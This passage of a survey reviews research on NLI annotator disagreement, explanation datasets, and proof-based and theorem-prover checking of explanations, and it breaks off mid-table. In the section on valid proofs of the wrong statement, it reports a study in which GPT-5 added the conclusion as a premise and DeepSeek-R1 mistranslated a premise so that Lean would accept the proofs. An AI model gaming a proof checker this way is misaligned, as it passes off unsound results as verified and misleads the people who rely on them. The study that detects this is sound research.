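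A rare label can still be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several ways of ranking labels to put errors first, and scored them by average precision, which would be 100 for a perfect ranking and was about 15 for a random one. Ranking labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them scored 32.5. Ranking them by how few approvals their explanations had received from the other three annotators scored 46.5. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, scored 31.3. Three trained annotators who had read the explanations thus identified errors better than 100 votes did, although they had the advantage of following the same instructions as the people whose errors they were detecting.

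### Sorting the reasons

To study reasons in bulk, researchers need to decide when two explanations give the same one. Highlights are not enough for this. In one example from *LiTEx*, two people marked the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people do not usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* instead sorts free-text explanations into eight categories:

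| Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Two expressions referring to the same person or thing |
| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning, such as active to passive |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms or opposites |
| Pragmatic | Meaning beyond the literal words, such as what a speaker implies |
| Absence of mention | Something in the hypothesis that the premise leaves open |
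| Logical structure conflict | A logical constraint, such as "only" or two properties that exclude each other |
| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts from outside the text, such as fire being hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Customs, norms or typical causes, such as what people wear to funerals |

The first six categories use only the text, while the last two also draw on knowledge of the world. Some categories differ only slightly. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" is semantic, but "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" is a logical conflict. Two annotators still agreed well on the categories, with a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

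In a sample of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, 61.2% had explanations from more than one *LiTEx* category, although all the explanations of a pair supported the same label. This is compatible with LiveNLI's 13%, because Jiang and colleagues counted only cases where the explanations differed greatly. Two explanations can fall into different *LiTEx* categories even if they rest on the same reading. *LiTEx* also split long explanations into parts, so one person could contribute two categories.

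In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the categories to LiveNLI and VariErr. (They describe VariErr's explanations as model-generated, but the four annotators wrote them.) One pair that appears in both datasets shows that annotators who agree on a reason can disagree on the label, and vice versa. The premise is about an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text gives no information on this. Another wrote "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic" and chose contradiction. Both noticed the same gap in the premise but disagreed about which label such a gap calls for. A third annotator also chose contradiction, but because someone planning to write about a topic probably knows enough to have realistic ideas about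 it.

Hong and colleagues report that shared categories are a better predictor than shared labels of how similar explanations are. They took four annotators from each dataset, grouped the items by how the four had split over the label, and measured how similar in meaning the explanations were within each group. In VariErr, labels and categories predicted the same order of similarity among the groups. In LiveNLI, the explanations were slightly more similar when the annotators had split two against two (55.3 out of 100) than when they had split three against one (54.5), and agreement on categories followed the same pattern. The evidence for categories over labels depends largely on this difference of less than one point, and they call the result tentative.

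They also found that two annotators who used the same category usually chose the same label, while two who chose the same label often used different categories. This fits the idea that reasons vary more than labels. We would also expect it because there are eight categories and only three labels, and some categories go mostly with one label. For example, explanations based on absence of mention usually support neutral.

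### Habits of individual annotators

People also differ in the kinds of reasons they prefer and in how often they choose a given label. Among the four LiveNLI annotators, one relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. In VariErr, one annotator chose neutral almost 60% of the time and another 44%.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, asked whether disagreement in VariErr comes mainly from difficult items or from lasting differences between annotators. They modelled the probability that annotator k, acting as judge, accepts a label that annotator i gave to item j:

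log(p / (1 − p)) = α + writer_i + judge_k + item_j + match_ik

Here α sets the overall acceptance rate. The other terms raise or lower it according to who wrote the explanation, who judged it, which item it concerned, and how much that writer and judge tended to agree. The more a term varies, the more of the disagreement it accounts for. The standard deviation was 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for writer-judge pairs, and 0.13 for writers. Acceptance therefore depended much more on who judged an explanation than on who wrote it, so some annotators were consistently stricter than others.

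Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators describe the disagreement better than difficult items do, though they call this evidence rather than proof. Two people who regularly accept each other's explanations may share an interpretation, but they may also share a bad habit, such as relying too much on word overlap. The conclusion also depends on what counts as an error. Items varied more than annotators (0.74 against 0.30) when an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, but annotators varied far more than items (1.19 against 0.05) when it was defined as a label that its annotator later rejected. The second result may only mean that some people change their minds more readily than others. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much annotators vary is also rough.

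If annotators have stable habits, a model might learn to imitate them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They first checked whether a simple classifier could tell VariErr's four annotators apart. They converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the part that reflected the sentence pair. The classifier named the right annotator 57% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% by chance. It was right 96% of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by the same person.

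They then trained a separate version of a small language model for each annotator. The first stage was ordinary training on that person's labels and explanations. The second compared the person's response to a pair, z⁺, with another annotator's response to the same pair, z⁻, where both had chosen the same label. Training reduced the loss:

L = −log σ(β[r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)])

Here r(z) is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives response z and the probability it gave z after the first stage. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the target annotator's response becomes more probable relative to the other one. The other response is assumed only to be less typical of that annotator, not to be wrong.

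With Alibaba's Qwen3, the trained model gave the target annotator's label 63% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best method that used prompts alone. The second stage made the model's output slightly easier to recognise as the target's but did not improve its choice of labels. Even after this stage, another language model that saw one output at a time matched it to the right annotator only 33% of the time. The model may also have partly learned writing style, since the annotators differed in features such as length and how often they used words like "might".

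*Fine-Grained Perspectives* reports far larger gains on the same dataset. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) built a model that predicts each VariErr annotator's labels and then generates an explanation in that annotator's style. Their score for labels rose from 70.5 to 93.9 out of 100 when they added explanations. It is hard to see how the explanations could have caused this, because in one version of the system nothing passes back from the explanation generator to the classifier, and in the other the classifier stays fixed while the generator learns. In the first version, the generator's training prompts also contained the correct labels. The test set had only 50 items, and they did no significance tests.

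### Models that check explanations and weigh readings

Annotating VariErr took each annotator about 41 hours, so researchers have looked for ways to automate the work. Zuo and colleagues had models score their own explanations in EVADE, and also used the scores to find errors. They counted a label as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

The models were not good at finding the errors that VariErr's annotators had found in their own work. The best setup, in which Llama 3.3 70B was given the explanations of all four models together, reached an average precision of 26.8. Only this setup beat a simpler method, which tracked a small classifier's confidence in each label during training and scored 22.8.

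Removing the errors that models flagged was more useful than removing the ones people flagged. Zuo and colleagues trained two small classifiers on VariErr's labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted the ChaosNLI label distributions of other pairs. One of their measures was F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. Removing the errors people had flagged lowered one classifier's F1 from 0.58 to 0.55, while removing the ones models had flagged raised F1 in every setup, to 0.64 at best. But in 23 of 24 comparisons, the predicted percentages came no closer to the crowd's. The test may also underrate the human judgments, because ChaosNLI's percentages still include any errors its 100 workers made.

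In *Threading the Needle*, Chen and colleagues tried to get around models' tendency to justify any label. A reasoning model often compares several answers in its chain of thought before choosing one. For a question about how someone feels after retaking and passing a failed test, DeepSeek's R1 went through "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" in turn and gave points in favor of each.

Chen and colleagues had a model extract every statement for or against each answer from such chains. The extracted statements sometimes included material that was not in the original, so the researchers replaced each one with the most similar clause from the chain. On VariErr, this raised the statements' similarity to those a person had picked out from 0.68 to 0.81, though the check covered only ten chains.

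To test whether the statements reflected human disagreement, the researchers gave them to small language models and had the models rank the three labels. They then measured how well these rankings correlated with people's, where 1 means an identical order. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.50 without explanations, 0.61 with supporting statements from R1 and 0.74 with the explanations VariErr's annotators had written. Statements against a label helped less, perhaps because the chains' reasons for rejecting an answer tended to be vague. The mined statements thus provide some of the benefit of people's explanations, but they do not show that people had those reasons in mind.

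### Remedies that keep the label

Collecting reasons is expensive, and some researchers prefer to improve the labels. The most direct way is to train and test models on the distribution of annotators' labels. This preserves minority answers and doesn't require anyone to read explanations, but Nighojkar and colleagues note that models still predicted the distributions less well than people did. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the order of the labels instead of their exact percentages, because the order changes less from one group of annotators to another.

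Nighojkar and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the neutral label, which they argue covers two different situations. In a "true neutral", a reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, while in a "conflicting neutral", there are strong reasons for both. In one SNLI item, the label depends on which way two embracing people are facing. They face opposite ways in an ordinary hug, but the same way if one is hugging the other from behind. Annotators disagreed so much that the item has no gold label, and researchers leave such items out of training.

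Some researchers had put low-agreement items like this into a fourth class called "disagreement". Nighojkar and colleagues compared this scheme with three alternatives, each of which split one label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) into a high-agreement and a low-agreement class. They trained five models on each scheme, and all five did worst on the one with the "disagreement" class, probably because that class mixes items that lean towards entailment with items that lean towards contradiction. Splitting any of the three labels worked better, so the result is not specific to neutral. It also shows only which classes models can tell apart, not whether low-agreement neutrals involve conflicting reasons.

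Explanations could show which kind of neutral an annotator meant. Nighojkar and colleagues knew of no dataset that recorded this, so they had to infer conflict from the spread of votes. In LiveNLI and VariErr, an annotator can choose both entailment and contradiction and give a reason for each, which records the conflict directly.

They also criticise two other ways of refining the labels. One replaces the labels with a scale of how likely the hypothesis is. This puts both kinds of neutral near the middle, and later researchers found that training on such data can make models worse at other tasks. The other distinguishes strict from loose readings. On a loose reading, for example, a woman who is cutting a tomato is slicing it, but on a strict reading this doesn't follow, because she might be cutting it into squares. Nighojkar and colleagues object that nobody has defined "strict" clearly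 enough for annotators to apply it.

Another option is to detect the ambiguity itself. AmbiEnt (2023) is a dataset built around ambiguous sentences, and Chathuri Jayaweera and Bonnie Dorr argued in 2025 that NLI should include ambiguity detection. This would suit the embrace example, where each way of hugging leads to a definite answer. It would help less with the Stephanopoulos example, because the hypothesis makes two claims and annotators differ over which one to judge. It might not help at all with the pair about the author's hunches, because two annotators understood the premise the same way and still chose different labels.

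## Proof-based designs: explanations a program can check

The re-annotation studies depended on people reading every explanation. A benchmark needs faster marking because researchers run it again for each new model, but programs mark free text badly. Abzianidze explains why by comparing explanations with machine translation. A source sentence limits what a good translation can say, so a program can compare a new translation with existing ones. An NLI pair limits its explanations far less. Each e-SNLI validation pair has three explanations, and the longest averages about 18 words while the shortest averages about 9. Scores that count shared words, such as BLEU, therefore fail to separate good explanations from mediocre ones. Researchers usually mark 50 to 100 explanations by hand instead, which is slow and hard for another team to repeat.

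Abzianidze finds four shortcomings in the explanation tasks that existed in 2023:

- Programs cannot reliably score the explanations. This applies to all free text, including chain of thought.
- The explanations are too coarse, leaving out how one statement leads to another.
- Some tasks omit contradiction or neutral pairs.
- Some tasks use artificial sentences and inferences.

Giving explanations a fixed structure addresses the first problem. Three such designs, based on rules, entailment trees and tableaux, differ in how they deal with the other problems.

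### Trees of facts and rules

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced a family of datasets called RuleTaker. A program generated small theories of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, worked out everything that followed from them, and turned them into English with templates. Models had to classify statements as true or false. The best models were right 99% of the time, and one trained on questions of up to three steps answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly. Clark and colleagues left open whether the models were "reasoning".

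Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model to output a proof as well. To prove that Charlie is quiet, for example, it combines numbered facts and rules from the input:

| Starting point | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 16: Charlie is blue. | Rule 11: If someone is blue then they are kind. | Charlie is kind. |
| Charlie is kind. | Rule 12: Kind people are young. | Charlie is young. |
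| Charlie is young, and fact 5: Charlie is big. | Rule 18: If someone is big and young then they are quiet. | Charlie is quiet. |

A proof counts as correct only if its tree of facts and rules exactly matches a valid one. This test is reasonably fair because the theories are small enough for a program to list every valid proof, even though some questions have more than 3,000.

On five-step questions, ProofWriter and an earlier system, PRover, both got 99.3% of the answers right. But 86.4% of ProofWriter's proofs were correct, compared with 65.1% of PRover's, a difference that answer accuracy alone would not have shown. Proof scores fell as proofs grew longer, in part because a proof with even one wrong step gets no credit.

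The main limitation is that the material is synthetic. In one version, crowd workers reworded the facts and rules. A model trained only on the templates scored 66% on the reworded text, and training on that text raised the score to 98%. Rewording adds variety to the sentences, but Abzianidze points out that the patterns of inference remain artificial.

The trees also do not show how a rule applies to a fact. Suppose the cat likes the rabbit, and anyone who likes the bald eagle does not like the rabbit. It follows that the cat does not like the bald eagle, but this requires using the rule backwards, which people often find difficult. A tree containing just the fact and the rule would not show whether the model had made that inference. In many of the RuleTaker datasets, the same answer would also follow without the rule, because any statement that cannot be proved counts as false.

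That convention also excludes neutral pairs. Another version of the data allows the answer "unknown", but the proof for that answer is the word "None".

### Entailment trees

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 trees based on real school science questions. Each tree leads from general facts to a statement that combines a question with its correct answer. Three trained annotators built the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each and some 600 paid hours in total.

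The trees average 3.2 steps. One step combines the facts that reflective objects reflect light waves and that a mirror is a reflective object to conclude that mirrors reflect light waves. The input contains the two facts but not the conclusion, so the model has to write the conclusion before using it in the next step.

Dalvi and colleagues set three versions of the task. In the first, the model receives only the facts it needs. In the second, those facts are mixed with 15 to 20 irrelevant ones, and in the third, the model has to search a large collection of facts. In all three, a program compares the model's tree with the annotators' tree, which it treats as the only valid one, ignoring differences in order. This is reasonable when the model has only the necessary facts, since there is rarely another way to combine them. For the third version, Dalvi and colleagues removed facts similar to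 the necessary ones from the collection, but they concede that this is not foolproof. Their model produced a perfect tree for 35% of the questions in the easiest version.

EntailmentBank's sentences are more natural than RuleTaker's, but Abzianidze has other objections. All the trees prove entailment, so contradiction and neutral pairs are missing. Each step is also a small NLI problem with the label "entailment" and no explanation of its own. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) cuts the trees into these steps and treats each as a separate inference.

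Abzianidze's last objection is that comparing trees penalises paraphrases. If the annotators wrote "Eruptions block sunlight" and a model wrote "Eruptions keep sunlight out", the model could lose marks for a correct step. The marking problem that the tree was meant to solve remains because the intermediate conclusions are free text.

### Proof by failed counterexample

Abzianidze proposes using semantic tableaux, a proof method from the 1950s. A tableau tests a relation by searching for a counterexample, which is a situation where the premise is true and the hypothesis false for entailment, or where both are true for contradiction.

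The search breaks the sentences into simpler statements and splits into branches wherever there is more than one possibility. Each branch describes a kind of situation and closes when two of its statements cannot both be true. If every branch closes, no counterexample exists, which proves the relation. Abzianidze compares this to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, in which a careful reasoner tests a conclusion by looking for a situation that would refute it.

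The proofs would come from an existing program, LangPro (Abzianidze, 2017). Its formulas stay close to the original English, so its rules can apply directly to a phrase like "many birds". It has about 80 rules and takes facts about words from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

One of its proofs shows that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly". It uses the fact that "many" is upward monotone, which means that

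if many birds X, and everything that Xs also Ys, then many birds Y.

Here X is "hover high" and Y is "fly". Either something hovers high without flying, or everything that hovers high also flies, and the tableau has a branch for each possibility.

| Branch | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1. Many birds hover high. | Assumed true |
| Both | 2. Few birds fly. | Assumed true |
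| Left | 3. Some thing, c, hovers high. | First possibility |
| Left | 4. c does not fly. | First possibility |
| Left | 5. c hovers. | Statement 3, without "high" |
| Right | 6. Many birds fly. | Statement 1 and the second possibility |
| Right | 7. Few birds fly. | Statement 2 |

Hovering is a kind of flying, so statements 4 and 5 conflict and the left branch closes. The right branch closes because "many" and "few" cannot both be true of the same birds and the same activity. Since the two sentences are not both true in any situation, they contradict each other.

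Abzianidze would turn such proofs into four tasks of increasing detail:

1. The model lists the necessary facts about words. In this case, hovering is a kind of flying, and "many" excludes "few".
2. It also lists the inference rules, including repetitions.
3. It gives the facts about words and the tree of statements, without naming the rules.
4. It gives the complete proof.

The first two would receive an F-score, such as F1. In all four, a model can identify words by their positions in the original sentences, so paraphrase does not affect the score.

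The bird example also shows that a proof can depend on one reading of a sentence. Ten thousand birds are many, but they are few out of ten million. On that reading both sentences could be true, and the right branch would stay open. Someone who labelled the pair neutral might have read it this way. Abzianidze plans to have experts review cases where LangPro and the annotators disagree, and expects LangPro's label to replace the human one in many of them. That would correct some errors, but it could also discard the kind of valid disagreement that LiveNLI recorded.

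Neutral labels remain hard to explain. LangPro builds one tableau for entailment and another for contradiction, and labels the pair neutral if neither closes or both do. A branch may stay open because a real counterexample exists, or because LangPro lacks a fact about a word, has parsed a sentence incorrectly or has reached its limit on rule applications. In principle, two example situations could explain a neutral label, one with the hypothesis true and one with it false. Abzianidze leaves the design of such explanations to future work.

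### How reliable LangPro's proofs are

Abzianidze (2020), in *Learning as Abduction*, tested LangPro on SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of fairly simple sentences. LangPro reached 84.4% accuracy, about the same as people. Its "entailment" and "contradiction" answers were right 94.3% of the time (precision), but it found only 67.9% of the pairs with those labels (recall). A benchmark made from its proofs would therefore omit about a third of the provable pairs, even on SICK. Abzianidze expects at least 20,000 proofs from more than a million existing NLI pairs. That would be over ten times the size of EntailmentBank, but it would contain only pairs that suit this prover, which does not handle comparatives or counting, for example.

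The precision figure is also weaker evidence of the proofs' quality than it seems, because it measures only whether the labels are right. LangPro reached 84.4% with the help of extra facts about words, which it learned by running proofs backwards. When it could not prove a labelled pair, it searched for the smallest fact that would close the open branches. In one run it learned 312 such facts, and Abzianidze judged only 26.6% of them correct. Another 28.8% were wrong, 28.9% were correct relations in reverse, and 15.7% held only in certain contexts.

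For example, LangPro learned that a star is a kind of sky from a SICK pair in which looking toward the stars entails looking toward the sky. A proof that uses this learned fact gets the right label for a false reason, which is the failure explanation tasks are supposed to detect. The planned expert review might miss it because it covers only proofs whose labels differ from the annotators'. A safer source of proofs would be LangPro without the learned facts, which had a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 62.2%.

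### Checking ordinary explanations with a theorem prover

LangPro writes its own proofs and does not check explanations that people have written. Valentino and colleagues checked such explanations by having specialists translate them into logic. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Explanation-Refiner, which automates the process by having a language model translate the explanations and a theorem prover check the result. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved version, Faithful-Refiner.

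In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a smiling woman playing the violin, the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." The language model translates the explanation as

∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))

and the hypothesis as

∃x ∃y ∃e (Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y))

The second formula means that there is a playing event e in which a woman x plays an instrument y. The prover, Isabelle, then derives the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation.

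If Isabelle finds no proof, the language model drafts one step by step, and Isabelle identifies the step that fails. The model uses this to rewrite the explanation, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the premise describes a man and a woman on a park bench, and the hypothesis is "People outside". The explanation was only that a man and woman are at the park. Isabelle could not derive from this that they were people or that they were outside, so the explanation had to include both facts.

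Quan and colleagues tested the systems on 100 items from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of explanations that Isabelle could verify before and after rewriting:

| Dataset | Explanation-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 | Faithful-Refiner with GPT-4o | Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 25% → 69% | 39% → 89% | 41% → 95% |
| QASC | 4% → 38% | 10% → 79% | 17% → 90% |
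| WorldTree | 3% → 31% | 9% → 56% | 7% → 73% |

The initial figures probably understate how many of the original explanations are valid. Valentino and colleagues' annotators judged most e-SNLI explanations valid, and more than a third of those in WorldTree. The samples may have differed, but translation errors must account for some of the gap. When Quan and colleagues turned off the repair of syntax errors such as missing brackets, the initial rate for DeepSeek-V3 on the same e-SNLI explanations fell from 41% to 28%.

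The final figures measure how often the system could produce an explanation that led to a proof. This is useful for building a collection of valid explanations, but the figures provide little information about the quality of the original explanations. A valid explanation can also contain a false statement.

The verdict also depends on which logic the prover uses. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, adapted Faithful-Refiner to four logics and tested it on 103 problems, many of them about medical ethics. If someone is obliged to submit an assignment, they are also permitted to. First-order logic needs an extra premise to derive this, but a logic called KD has it as a built-in rule:

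Oφ → Pφ

In the logic KD, if φ is obligatory, then φ is permitted. With KD, GPT-4o produced valid explanations for 77.67% of the problems, the best result in the study. First-order logic did worst overall but best on common-sense problems. The same explanation may therefore fail in one logic and pass in another.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A theorem prover checks whether a conclusion follows from the formulas it receives, but not whether those formulas mean the same as the English sentences. Mistranslating "some" as "all" in a premise can even make a proof easier, since a stronger premise supports more conclusions.

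Faithful-Refiner has a step in which the language model checks for such errors. Removing it hardly affected the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 95% to 96% on e-SNLI and from 90% to 93% on QASC, and fell from 73% to 70% on WorldTree. But Quan and colleagues also checked samples of 100 translations by hand and found more errors with words like "some" and "all" without the step, so these errors hardly show up in the success rate.

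Such mistakes, which Isabelle cannot detect, were common in the harder material. In a version of Faithful-Refiner with this check but without syntax repair, 27% of DeepSeek-V3's WorldTree translations had errors with "some" or "all", and 21% had errors with "if ... then". On e-SNLI, the figures were 11% and 4%.

Quan and colleagues also tested the translations automatically by turning the formulas back into English and measuring their similarity to the original sentences. The average similarity was 0.79 on e-SNLI and 0.60 on WorldTree, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure can miss serious errors. In their example, a translation of "The boy is inside of the building" that left out the building still scored 0.81, above the e-SNLI average.

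Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether newer models exploit this gap by writing formulas that make a proof succeed. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean, another proof checker. When the models did both in one pass, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their output. Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating, and the models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof. A language model judged the translations faithful in 77% of the 124 wrong answers.

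The results changed when the models had to translate first and then prove the conclusion without altering the translation. Over three runs of all the problems, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Added premises are easy to detect by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but it sometimes mistranslated at the first stage, where there was nothing to compare the translation against.

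*FOL-Proof* (2026) proposes a check on the translation itself. A sentence N may have several acceptable readings, which together form the set M(N). A translation φ passes if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them:

∃I ∈ M(N) : φ ≡ I

The system certifies the translation, reports that it matches no reading of the sentence, rejects it as badly formed, or abstains. This would catch a translation that no reasonable reader would accept, but it would not establish which reading the writer intended. If two people disagreed about what a sentence means, the system could certify both of their translations.

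### Whether a proof shows how the model reached its answer

LangPro produces its proof and its answer through the same process, because the label depends on which tableau closes. With neural networks, the connection between the proof and the answer depends on how the system works.

Tafjord and colleagues built two versions of ProofWriter. One writes its answer first and then the whole proof, so the written proof cannot have produced the answer. The other derives one new fact at a time from the theory, without being given the question, and adds each fact to the input until it can derive no more. The system then checks whether the statement in question, or its negation, is among the derived facts.

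Tafjord and colleagues call the second version's proofs faithful, which is true of the sequence of steps, since each conclusion was part of the input for later steps. But within a step, the network outputs a conclusion along with the facts and rule that supposedly support it, and it may not have used them to reach that conclusion. The two versions had almost identical proof scores, so exact matching cannot distinguish a proof that led to the answer from one written afterwards.

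An example from Kim and colleagues' tests shows how a valid proof can hide the important decision. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs another premise linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead wrote the last Olympics into its translation of the original premise, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its chain of thought contained the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Lean accepted the proof, the answer was correct, and the language model acting as judge missed the mistranslation. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as a premise. Lean accepted that proof too, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain".

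## Training and prompting experiments: what explaining does to the answers

One version of ProofWriter answers before it writes a proof, and the other derives its proof before it answers. Systems that explain in ordinary sentences differ in the same way, and some write an explanation for every possible label before choosing one. The order matters because only text written before the answer can influence it directly. Training a model to write an explanation after the answer may still change how the model chooses labels.

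### Answering first and explaining first

Camburu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds on e-SNLI. Their answer-first network converts the two sentences into a list of numbers. A classifier uses the list to choose a label, and a text generator uses it to write an explanation. The generator also receives a label to explain, which is the gold label during training and the classifier's choice during testing, so if the classifier is wrong in testing, the generator explains the wrong label.

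Training reduces a joint loss:

L = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation

The label loss is high when the network gives the gold label a low probability, and the explanation loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the words a person wrote. The explanation loss is a sum over every word, so it is much larger than the label loss, and the weight α compensates for this. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

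In the explain-first system, the label network receives only the explanation. The writing network learns only from human explanations, which amounts to setting α to 0. One version of the writing network has attention, which lets it use individual words of the two sentences as it generates the explanation.

| System | Labels correct | Explanations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | none written |
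| Answer, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then answer | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then answer, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations by hand, with partial credit. They graded the answer-first network's explanations only for the 80 of the first 100 test items that it had labelled correctly. They describe grading the first 100 explanations from the explain-first systems, so the percentages may not be based on the same kind of sample.

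The researchers concluded that explaining first lowers accuracy somewhat but gives more assurance that correct labels rest on correct reasons. The drop in accuracy is well established because it was measured on the whole test set of about 10,000 pairs and is several times larger than the variation between training runs. The 30-point gain in correct explanations is less certain. About half of it came with attention, which the answer-first network lacked, and the remaining 15 points barely exceed the margin of error for such small samples. Those 15 points may also have little to do with order, because the researchers tuned the answer-first network for its labels and the explain-first networks for their explanations.

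### What a network can explain without the premise

Camburu and colleagues' hypothesis-only test produced 66 correct labels out of 100 but an explanation score of only 6.83. They took this to mean that superficial cues are about ten times less useful for explaining than for labelling.

The factor of ten exaggerates the difference, because random guessing gets a third of the labels right but almost never produces a correct explanation. It is fairer to compare each network with a similar one that saw both sentences. Without the premise, the label network reached almost four fifths of the accuracy it was compared against (66% against 84%), while the explanation network reached about a seventh of the corresponding score (6.83 against 49.8). Cues in the hypothesis therefore still helped far more with labels than with explanations.

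With only 100 items, the true explanation score could be between about 3 and 14. Even 14 is low enough for the main finding to hold, but the range is too wide for any exact ratio to be meaningful. The experiment also used separate networks for the two tasks, so it cannot show that a network trained on both would stop using cues to choose its labels.

### Explaining every label before choosing

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argued that explain-first systems also choose the label first. To explain the correct label, the first network must already have determined it. The wording of the explanation then reveals the label, a problem known as label leakage, so the second network only has to recognise the type of explanation.

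NILE instead writes an explanation for each of the three labels and then compares them. Kumar and Talukdar fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2, each on human explanations of one label. For a new pair, each copy argues for its own label. A classifier based on another language model, RoBERTa, then gives each label x a score:

score(x) = s(premise, hypothesis, explanation for x)

The label with the highest score is the prediction. In this version, the classifier receives one explanation at a time, so it would give all three labels the same score if it did not use the explanations.

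The classifier could still ignore the content of the explanations. Explanations in e-SNLI follow patterns tied to each label, so the classifier could learn to recognise an entailment explanation by its pattern and then decide from the sentence pair alone whether the label is correct. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the correct explanation had to score higher than explanations of the same label taken from other pairs.

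They then tested whether the labels depended on the explanations by replacing each explanation with a random one for the same label. The classifier trained without the extra examples fell only from 91.6% to 88.1% accuracy. The one trained with them fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to chance. The extra examples had made the classifier use the content of the explanations.

This test is limited because a random explanation usually concerns different people and objects. The classifier may have learned only to check that the explanation and the pair are about the same things, not whether the explanation is true. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the system could learn other biases, and see its main advantage as making such biases easy to test for.

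NILE labeled 90.7% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 91.5% for a similar classifier that used no explanations. Counting only items with correct labels, five non-expert graders accepted 91% of NILE's explanations and 92% of those from an explain-first system that Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt with the same language models. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations differently, but the rise from their 64% suggests that much of the earlier system's weakness came from poor text generation.

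NILE did better than the rebuilt explain-first system on unfamiliar data. When both had trained only on SNLI, NILE got 73% of MultiNLI labels right and the explain-first system got 56%. The classifier without explanations got 79%, so requiring explanations still reduced accuracy.

### Several explanations for one label

NILE generates one explanation per label. In *LIREx*, Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) objected that a label can have several valid explanations. In their example, the premise describes a man standing on his motorbike and the hypothesis is "A man sitting in a car." One person might explain the contradiction by saying that nobody can stand and sit at the same time, and another by saying that a motorbike is not a car. A system that learns to produce only one of these explanations misses part of how people reason about the pair.

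They also objected to making a model argue for wrong labels. If the premise is that a man is playing the drums and the hypothesis is that he is playing a musical instrument, an argument for contradiction has to be false. One such argument was "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument."

LIREx tries to avoid both problems in four steps:

1. For each label, a network highlights the words of the hypothesis that could support it.
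2. A text generator writes an explanation from each set of highlights, without being told the label.
3. A selector picks one of the three explanations.
4. A final network chooses the label from the pair and the selected explanation.

When no words support a label, the first network tends to highlight words relevant to the correct label instead, which makes the generator less likely to produce a false argument.

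LIREx reached 91.87% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 91.55% for the same type of classifier without explanations. The difference is statistically significant but is only about 30 pairs out of 10,000. On MultiNLI, without further training, LIREx scored 0.27 points lower than that classifier on one test set and 0.06 points higher on the other.

The explanations also had little influence on the final label. When Zhao and Vydiswaran removed them from the last network's input, SNLI accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. The selector is an ordinary NLI classifier that picks the explanation for the label it scores as most likely. LIREx therefore generates the explanations first, but predicts a label before choosing which one to use.

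### Training on explanations and adversarial tests

A later experiment found much larger gains from explanations, even though the model gave its answer first. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, fine-tuned language models to write answers such as "No it is neutral because", followed by an explanation. They compared these models with others trained to give only the label. Many of their tests were adversarial, meaning that the items were designed to defeat superficial cues. The table shows the results for T5-3B, a model from Google with 3 billion parameters:

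| Test | Label only | Label, then explanation |
|---|---|---|
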